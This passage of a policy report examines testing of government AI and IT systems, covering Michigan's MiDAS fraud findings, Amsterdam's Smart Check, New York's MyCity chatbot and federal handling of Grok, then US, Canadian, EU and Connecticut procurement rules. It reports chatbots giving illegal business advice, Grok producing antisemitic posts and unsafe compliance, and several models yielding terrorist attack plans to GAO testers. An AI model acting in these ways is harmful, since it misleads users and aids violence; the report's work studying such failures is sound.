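A funder also needs enough staff to read what it receives. In fiscal years 2000 and 2001, according to a GAO review that HHS cited when it adopted the rule, federal agencies answered more than 90 percent of states' requests about single programmes within the required 60 days, but only 74 percent of requests that involved several programmes, as Oregon's project later did. CMS's repository for HealthCare.gov held several thousand documents by mid-2013. CMS had intended staff to review them routinely for problems, but the HHS Office of Inspector General found that staff did not appear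 to do so, and a direct report could easily have gone unreviewed too.

There is little evidence of how well the rule works in practice. CMS's guidance explains when the agency will consider a review but gives no count of the reviews it has required or the launches they have changed. The rule was in force when states' Medicaid systems made the renewal errors revealed in 2023, but CMS may not have required a review of those systems, so the errors do not prove that a reviewer missed the fault.

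Oregon later tried to regulate who receives such reports. In 2014 First Data described a state bill that would require outside reviewers on technology projects worth more than $5 million and require the officials who received their reports to act on any problems. State law now requires agencies to send quality assurance reports to the appropriate people, and state auditors recommended tracking whether agencies comply. In slides for the 2025 legislature, the Oregon Secretary of State rated that recommendation partially implemented because the state tracked the reports for only some project phases and still lacked a complete list of who should receive them.

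## Has testing before adoption caught bad government AI systems?

Testing before adoption has caught at least one bad system. In 2023 Amsterdam tried out a model for detecting welfare fraud, found that it was biased and hardly better than the city's staff, and dropped it. Michigan ran an automated fraud system for almost two years and worked out how often it was wrong only after switching it off. New York City kept a chatbot online for nearly two years after journalists showed that it was telling businesses to break the law. US federal officials raised concerns about the chatbot Grok, but the Pentagon adopted it.

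Unlike HealthCare.gov and Cover Oregon, which plainly did not work, these four systems all ran. The question was whether their answers were right or safe, and a project office that tracks its schedule and defect count can easily miss wrong or unsafe answers. Michigan's system followed fixed rules, while the other three used machine learning.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, find people guilty of fraud without any member of staff looking at the case. The agency wrote the rules, which it called logic trees, and the software company FAST Enterprises coded them. The process went as follows, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*:

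1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If the claimant missed the deadline or chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if the claimant had also said that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
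5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it moved to intercept tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she never saw. In 2015, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. An examiner had opened her case, but the finding came from the same rules.

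Fraud requires intent, but those rules gave MiDAS no way to tell whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. An evaluator could have noticed this by reading the requirements, before FAST had written any code.

The wage comparison was also faulty. People claimed benefits by the week, but the agency often had only an employer's figure for a whole quarter, so it spread the wages evenly across the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have been earning wages while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) attributed 72 percent of one group of reversals to spreading wages this way.

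Michigan paid for what a contract called "independent oversight", but the contractor, CSG Government Solutions, also ran the office that managed the project and advised the agency on fraud policy. CSG recommended spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Its employees worked alongside state staff and used state email addresses, and in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022) the court found the company "entwined" with the agency. An agency manager testified that CSG mainly kept the project on schedule and within budget and made sure that MiDAS did what the agency had asked for. This work was at best verification, and MiDAS may well have met the agency's requirements.

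However, CSG also sensibly advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and let examiners make them. The agency automated the decisions anyway. As with Gartner's report on Phoenix, the people who received the advice had no duty to follow it.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state's auditor published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016, and the agency said it generally agreed with the findings. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the audit found that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The backlog had started growing before MiDAS launched, so it was not a clear warning of a fault in the software.

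The error rate came out later still, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested a review of the cases that MiDAS had decided automatically. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by January 2017 the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 percent. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results that August. The state had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were wrongful, and the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

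A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the benefits. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received money they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. Bridge Michigan has described the system as flagging 40,000 people who had made valid claims, which seems to conflict with the agency's account and may confuse cases with people. The agency had an obvious interest in describing the cases as unintentional overpayments, but even by its account MiDAS was usually wrong to accuse people of fraud, the accusation that carried the penalty.

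The 44 percent figure suggests that adding a human reviewer is not enough. Staff could in principle overrule the computer, but they worked from the same logic trees. The investigators' cases may have differed from the rest, so comparing the two rates doesn't show exactly how much the investigators helped.

The program's error rate was near 85 percent, so an examiner who checked a hundred of its findings by hand before it sent any letters would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The agency's supervisors won their appeal in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

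### What Amsterdam measured

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications on whether they deserved a closer look. Before using it on real applicants, the city required that it lead to fewer investigations, a higher share of investigations ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than human caseworkers. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the code and documents and had the city run further tests.

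The city trained Smart Check on its past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant. These did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, although some could act as stand-ins for them. It was a type of model designed to show how each fact affects the score. The model could not reject anyone by itself. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

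For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared how the model treated different groups, and the result depends a great deal on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
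|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but on the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse. With any such model, if one group really does have more applications that need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, and settling on a measure was important because an evaluator who could pick one after seeing the results could pass or fail the same model.

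By the city's measure, the model was biased. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The existing process was also biased, but against women, whom staff wrongly investigated more often than men.

Amsterdam tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This removed nearly all of the gap between the two groups, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated people more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than a staff member at choosing which applications to investigate.

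### Why the pilot gave a different answer

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on every incoming application. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but led to more of them, and these were hardly more likely to find anything than before. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the pilot.

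The training data probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A cut-off that suited the training data would therefore be too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause. One likely contributor is that the city judged its correction on the same applications that had shown it was needed, which is a weak test of how it would work on new people. Chance may also have contributed, since three months of applications could include few people from some groups. The training labels were also partly subjective because they came from caseworkers' earlier judgements.

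In the pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the staff's initial screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Running the old system in parallel, as Gartner had advised for Phoenix, would have made that comparison possible. Because the pilot was live, some people also faced investigations they did not deserve.

The city built the model, tested it and decided what to do with it, so none of this was IV&V. It still reached an unwelcome conclusion about its own work. The targets it had set probably helped, because they made it hard to describe more investigations as a success. The journalists had also requested the records in January 2023, five months before the pilot, so officials knew that outsiders would be checking. One weakness of the self-testing was that the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran parts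 of its analysis for the journalists.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city used Microsoft's cloud service to run a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

In early 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot by asking it questions. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told businesses that they could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse to accept cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. These examples don't show how often the chatbot was wrong, but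 the questions were basic and the answers were in the city's own laws. The journalists had only black-box access, so the city's lawyers could have run the same test before the launch.

Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot online, arguing that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city corrected some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. It also told users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice, which undermined a service meant to tell business owners what the rules were. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

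Adams had the finding within days, but nothing required him to act on it. The chatbot closed only after his successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office with a $12 billion budget gap. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026. By 4 February, after more than two years of public testing, the city had taken it down with a note that the "beta test has ended".

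### What federal officials said about Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to judge because the most serious claims about it come from anonymous officials. This account therefore starts with what agencies have said publicly.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained its testing in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. A GSA safety team ran each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), then with an ordinary one and then a hostile one, and took the results to a safety board. In July 2025, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, apparently after a change to its system prompt. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that Grok's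 developer, xAI, apologised and blamed a code update.

In September, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency. An unnamed GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* that GSA's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the reported problems. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. GSA tested the model before the deal, but the testers worked for the agency that was negotiating it.

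The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, already had a contract with xAI. In December 2025 it announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* that it would add Grok in early 2026 to GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million military and civilian staff.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* made the warnings public in February 2026. It quoted a report in which a GSA team found that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This may be compatible with GSA's earlier approval, because a model can behave acceptably with the right instructions and badly without them. But its safety then depends on every agency setting it up correctly, and somebody would have to check that they do.

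Other claims rest on people whom the newspaper did not name:

- They said that the GSA report went to top agency officials. Futurism, summarising the newspaper's reporting, wrote that the concerns reached the head of GSA, Ed Forst.
- They said that a classified review by the National Security Agency in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models did not share.
- They said that recent tests showed Grok to be more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.
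- They said that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned partly because safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok up the chain of command.

These accounts are detailed and agree with one another, but outsiders cannot check the tests behind them, and officials who lost an internal argument have a reason to present their side. When asked, Johnson only pointed to a post in which he praised his team.

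Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency had rigorously evaluated Grok and followed its procedures, and that it stood by its decision. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future". Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

The concerns may have had some effect. In February 2026, GSA's platform for trying out models, USAi, still did not offer Grok, largely for safety reasons according to the anonymous sources, although any agency could buy it for 42 cents. Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask whether his department had tested Grok at all, but her letter is not evidence that it hadn't. In September, months later than planned, the Department of War put a version called Grok for Government on GenAI.mil, which by then had more than 1.7 million users.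 The department may have used the extra time to fix the problems, or the delay may have had nothing to do with safety. The September version may also have differed from the models that GSA tested in 2025.

Grok's rivals have also complied with unsafe requests. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO's investigators got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Grok. Rejecting Grok would therefore not have removed the risk, though it might have reduced it if reports that Grok was worse than its rivals are accurate.

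### The cases nobody hears about

These four cases cannot show how often testing works, because a system that an agency tests and declines to buy rarely makes the news. It harms nobody and leaves no contract. These four became public because MiDAS led to lawsuits, a records request revealed details of Smart Check, anyone could try the MyCity chatbot, and officials talked to reporters about Grok.

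Grok itself may be an example. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. The office's concerns reportedly included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red-teaming by xAI. If that is right, a check before purchase kept the model out for a time, but the public learned of it only because a later administration chose differently and people objected. Even outsiders who are paying attention may be unable to tell when a model has been rejected. When Grok was missing from USAi in August 2025, GSA said that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

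News coverage is a poor guide to how often testing works, because it can miss both rejected systems and undetected failures. If agencies tested 100 unsafe systems, quietly rejected 90 and adopted the other ten, reporters would eventually find some of the ten, and readers might conclude that testing never works. Coverage can also understate failures, because a bad system can stay in use for years if nobody measures its errors. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Nobody knows whether unreported rejections outnumber undetected failures.

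The published cases are better evidence of how testing succeeds or fails than of how often it does. For example, Amsterdam's pilot exposed faults that a careful test on past applications had missed, and this remains true however many other cities did the same without publicizing it. To estimate a success rate, agencies would have to list each system when they start testing it and later publish the result, even if they reject the system. Amsterdam came close to doing this. In its public register, the city described Smart Check before the outcome was known and said it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents.

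## What independent testing do government AI purchasing rules require?

US federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, but the rules let them do the testing themselves or leave it to the vendor. Someone in the same agency who did not help develop the system reviews a written assessment of it and sends comments to the official who accepts the risk. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check would probably have met these requirements, but a much weaker test might have too. Canada requires a review by an expert who may come from outside government, while the European Union mostly relies on developers to check their own products.

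### From advice to requirements

In June 2020 the World Economic Forum published a toolkit called *AI Procurement in a Box*, and the UK government, which had worked with the Forum, issued its own *Guidelines for AI procurement*. Both encouraged buyers to assess a system's likely effects early and to be wary of products whose workings they could not examine, but neither required agencies to test anything.

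Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which departments had to follow from April 2020, required an impact assessment, as well as peer review for systems with larger effects.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. It required agencies to test AI that affected rights or safety in realistic conditions. An office not directly involved in developing the system then had to review its documentation. A companion memorandum that autumn, M-24-18, covered purchases.

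The Trump administration replaced both on 3 April 2025. OMB director Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, now governs how agencies use AI. Vought told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster, but he kept the basic sequence of testing, internal review and sign-off.

### Which systems count as high-impact

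Besides rights and safety, the definition of high-impact AI covers decisions about access to services such as housing, credit and government programs. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, deciding who can receive benefits and detecting benefit fraud. A federal version of Smart Check would therefore be presumed high-impact.

An agency can take a system off the list if an official explains in writing why it does not meet the definition. The official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary. Under the memorandum, a system can meet the definition even with human oversight, but not if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. MiDAS is a reason to be sceptical when an agency justifies removing a system by saying that a person makes the final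 decision, because many wrongful findings still occurred with investigators involved.

The definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A federal copy of MiDAS would therefore not need the tests M-25-21 requires, although the general rules for government software would still apply. The exclusion keeps the memorandum from covering every payroll program and web form, but it also means that whether a system must be tested depends on how it works rather than how much harm it could do.

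A chatbot like New York's might not be covered for a different reason, because the 15 presumed uses involve AI that an agency relies on for a decision or action, and the city was not using the chatbot's answers to make its own decisions.

The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so weapons fall under the Pentagon's own rules. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices for high-impact AI, though OMB encourages them to.

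### What an agency has to test

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the outcomes expected in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. Such testing is closer to validation than to verification. The memorandum sets no pass mark or minimum number of cases, and it does not specify which office should run the test. The project office can therefore design the test, run it and judge the result.

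An agency without access to the source code, model or data must test the system another way. For example, Vought says the agency can query the service and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

Querying can work well, as it did for the journalists who tested New York's chatbot. Sending the data to the vendor is much weaker, because the vendor learns the questions and controls how the model is set up for the test. Even an honest vendor might choose unusually favourable settings, and a dishonest one could train the model on the test. The memorandum separately encourages agencies to check that vendors have not relied on the test data in training.

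The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment, which covers:

- the system's purpose and expected benefits, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessing the system, including after significant changes
- costs and expected savings
- the independent reviewer's comments
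- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The comparison with the existing process is a good requirement, and a similar one helped Amsterdam judge Smart Check. However, this list of minimum contents does not include the results of the pre-deployment test. A careful agency would include them anyway, but another could comply with the memorandum while keeping them in a separate file, and the reviewer might see only the assessment.

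### A reviewer from the same agency

The independent reviewer must work within the agency and must not have been involved in the system's development. The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps in the impact assessment. The agency must include any comments in the assessment and share them with the official who accepts the risk when that official makes the decision.

This is the strongest part of the procedure, and the Phoenix executives would have broken it by keeping quiet about Gartner's warning.

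The reviewer's independence is much weaker. The memorandum gives the reviewer no separate budget and no right to choose what to examine, and the reviewer assesses a document instead of the system. When an agency buys a finished product, its staff have usually had no part in developing it, so on a literal reading, a member of the office managing the purchase could qualify as the independent reviewer. An agency can and should choose someone more detached, but OMB could have closed this gap by also excluding people responsible for delivery.

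The comments may also reach someone who wants the system to go ahead. Agencies must let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. These officials know how the system will be used and will have to deal with its failures, but they are also likely to have requested it. The memorandum gives a reviewer who disagrees no right to appeal to a higher official.

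Agencies have some duty to act on what they find. If a high-impact system is not performing at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system. But the agency itself decides what level is appropriate and whether its measures are adequate. It can answer a reviewer's objection by signing off on the risk as acceptable.

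### Waivers and pilots

The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks in writing and conclude that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and must publish a summary where the law allows.

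These conditions are stricter than the ones NASA once set for skipping IV&V. Their weakness is that agencies appoint Chief AI Officers to promote AI as well as oversee it. Vought describes the officers as champions of their agency's AI goals. An officer who has spent a year encouraging a division to adopt a system may find it hard to insist on a test that would delay it.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. When possible, the people affected must be able to opt in or out. The agency should still follow the practices where it can.

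Some exemption for pilots makes sense because a pilot is a kind of test and can reveal things that earlier tests miss, as Amsterdam's did. But the memorandum does not define "limited". Amsterdam's pilot covered every new application, and New York's "beta test" was open to the whole public. An agency could prevent a pilot from becoming permanent by setting an end date at the start and requiring the full assessment before any extension.

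### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices, and they had to stop using any system that did not. M-24-10 had set the equivalent deadline at 1 December 2024, so its replacement gave agencies another 16 months to make existing systems comply.

It is unclear how well agencies met the new deadline, because M-25-21 did not require them to report on it publicly. Each agency has to keep its own documents and be ready to show them to OMB in a periodic review, with its annual list of AI uses, or on request. An agency could therefore comply fully without publishing any test results, and the public might not notice if it failed to comply.

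Agencies must publish some related records. Most must list their AI uses every year, although the Department of Defense does not have to list individual uses. They must also summarise any waivers and any decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, or state that they have none. Every two years until 2036, they must publish a plan for following the memorandum. None of these records has to include test results or a reviewer's comments.

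The number of waivers an agency reports is not a reliable measure of how well it tests its AI systems. An agency may report none because it tested everything properly, because it decided that few of its systems were high-impact, or because it is running the doubtful ones as pilots. Reporting several may only mean that the agency is more candid.

In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency inventories of AI uses it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Gaps in an inventory can leave systems untested, because an agency can't test a system it doesn't know it has. The inventories may have improved since then.

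A useful audit would collect the test results, the reviewer's comments and the signed acceptance of risk for a sample of high-impact systems, then compare their dates with each other and with the day each system went into use. If the test came after that day, or the signature came before the comments, the agency completed the paperwork without using it to make the decision.

### Testing before the contract is signed

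The second memorandum of April 2025, the Executive Office of the President's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers purchasing. It requires agencies to test bidders' proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts after that date. National security systems and intelligence agencies are again exempt, as are common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

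Before the solicitation, a team drawn from different parts of the agency lists the risks and, as far as it can, decides whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, the agency should normally disclose this in the solicitation and list the documents vendors will have to supply. The agency can then ask for access while companies are still competing for its business.

The memorandum also encourages agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and to consider building a test environment on their own networks. The test environment is the better idea, because an agency learns more by running the software itself than by watching the vendor run it.

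Once the agency has chosen a vendor, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every three or six months. The agency must use data it has defined itself for these evaluations. This test data should resemble the data the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must provide the access and time the agency needs.

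These terms conflict somewhat with M-25-21, which allows an agency to give its test data to the vendor. M-25-22 also lets vendors do the testing when that is "most appropriate", but the agency must then watch the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. An agency could reasonably satisfy both by giving the vendor one set of test cases and keeping another secret, which the agency would run through the live service. If the system did much better on the cases the vendor had seen, the agency would have reason to distrust the vendor's results. On a hosted service, the secret cases would become less useful with repeated use, because the vendor can see any question that reaches its computers unless the contract and technical arrangements prevent it.

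The Executive Office of the President calls all this "independent evaluation", meaning independent of the vendor, so the staff who test a bid may belong to the office that wants to buy the system.

A July 2025 executive order also bars agencies from buying large language models that don't follow "unbiased AI principles", and a December 2025 OMB memorandum set out what vendors should disclose. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors* (2025), this can include the results of tests for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. A company that resells another developer's model may also have to disclose the controls it has added. These disclosures are useful for planning a test, but they are the vendor's account of its own product.

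### GSA's contract clause of September 2026

The memoranda specify what agencies should put in their contracts. GSA has written a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for its own contracts. It posted the final text on 28 September 2026, and the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulation. The clause therefore took effect before formal rulemaking, which is still to come, and GSA could withdraw it.

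The clause covers fewer products than GSA first proposed. GSA's February draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into all its contracts for AI capabilities. The final version applies to chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A model that scores benefit applications, as Smart Check did, would normally fall outside the clause because it is not a language model. An agency buying such a model would have to negotiate its own testing rights under M-25-22.

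Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the provisions on testing and model changes paragraph by paragraph. Together with Will's quotations from the clause, this gives the following picture:

| Situation | What the agency gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to test the system | The right to run its own automated benchmarks on the live system, as set up for its users | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to supply the tools and interfaces |
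| The contractor replaces or retires a major version | At least 30 days with access to both the old and the new model | "Reasonable efforts" |
| The contractor replaces or retires a minor version | At least 15 days with both | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Another company retires the underlying model | Notice within five business days of the contractor hearing of it, and access to the successor when available | "Best efforts" on access, with no minimum period |
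| A material change weakens safeguards, reduces truthfulness or increases bias | Notice within seven days, describing the change, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm it found | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| It wants to stop using the system | The right to suspend use at any time | Nothing requires it to do so |

The right to test the live system is the most valuable of these. As with Grok, a model's safety can depend on how an agency sets it up, so testing the bare model or a demonstration copy may reveal little about the version staff will use. Wiley notes that the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which should stop a vendor from using a standard licence to refuse a test the clause allows.

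The government reserves a right to conduct "automated assessments", which may not cover human red-teaming, where people try to make the system misbehave. An agency that wants red-teaming should ask for it separately. Agencies should also decide who will run the benchmarks, because the right belongs to the government as a whole and could go unused if no office has the staff or test cases ready.

Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of tests on a new model and compare its answers with the old model's. A buyer without its own tests has only "a countdown", as Zava puts it, since thirty days is too short to design tests from scratch. It is also too short for a three-month trial like Amsterdam's.

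The window is also least reliable when the contractor does not control the model. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argues against the June draft that most contractors do not control the underlying model and cannot force its developer to disclose information. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency using that version through a reseller would have had just under two months to test a replacement if the reseller passed on the notice promptly. That time depended on Anthropic's schedule, not the reseller's contract.

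The seven-day notice is useful, but a harmful change could be in use for some time before the contractor discovers the damage, and the contractor then has seven more days to report it. An agency that reran a short set of tests every night could find out sooner.

For systems that act as agents, carrying out a series of steps on their own, the contractor must also provide a summary of the intermediate actions, the sources consulted and the models used, as far as the system records them. According to the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an evaluator can still use it to find errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file.

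The final clause allows but does not require the government to suspend use "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension lasted until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems, so the change removes a possible argument over whether they had been fixed.

### What else the government may test for

The government can also assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for this than earlier drafts, because GSA had cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles".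 Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to those principles on request.

Safety tests are also less credible without a published definition of failure, because a vendor can dismiss a bad result as political and an official can use one to justify a decision already made. Choosing the measure in advance, as Amsterdam did, would help with both problems. The agency could publish the definition and the pass mark while keeping the individual questions secret.

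### Canada, the EU and Connecticut

Other governments divide the work differently. Connecticut's 2023 law on state agencies' use of AI, for example, gives one department a role in checking the others.

| | US federal (M-25-21) | Canada | European Union | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or reviews | The agency tests, and a colleague reviews the assessment | The department tests, and one or more experts review the system | Usually the developer; public bodies also assess effects on rights | The agency, then the Department of Administrative Services |
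| Independent of whom | The development team | Depends on the expert, whom the department chooses | Usually nobody; an outside body assesses some biometric systems | Nobody before use; the agency afterwards |
| At what stage | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | Before the system goes live | Before sale, and again before first use by a public body | Before use, with further assessments afterwards |
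| With what access | Black-box access is enough | The government keeps a right to examine and test proprietary software for audits and similar purposes | The developer has everything; an outside body can see the data and, as a last resort, the model | Not specified |
| Who can waive or must approve | The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive | The Treasury Board must approve systems with the highest impact | A national authority can waive the check temporarily for exceptional reasons | No waiver procedure; the agency head judges the result |
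| What is published | A list of uses and summaries of waivers | The impact assessment, and the review or a summary of it | An entry in an EU database, with policing and migration entries kept private | A yearly list showing whether each system had an assessment before use |

Connecticut has the clearest hold point. Since February 2024, a state agency may not start using an AI system until it has assessed whether the system would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, and may not use it if the agency head decides that it would. The federal rules mostly don't require agencies to act on what an assessment finds. However, the official who judges the evidence in Connecticut also runs the agency that wants the system. The test is also narrow, because a system that is equally wrong about everyone could pass. The Department of Administrative Services is better placed to be critical, but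 it assesses systems already in use, which may already have harmed people.

The peer review required by Canada's directive comes closest to IV&V. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels. Systems at levels II and III need at least one expert review, and those at level IV need two. The expert can be an official from another public institution, an academic, a researcher at a non-profit organisation or a hired contractor. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

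An academic from outside government is far more independent than a colleague in the same department. But the department picks the expert, and a hired contractor could end up in the same position as S.i. Systems on Phoenix. The duty to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, is a partial safeguard because outsiders can see whether the expert examined the right things. A full review is much better, since the department can leave the awkward parts out of a summary. The directive also doesn't specify whether the expert runs any tests or only reads the department's test results.

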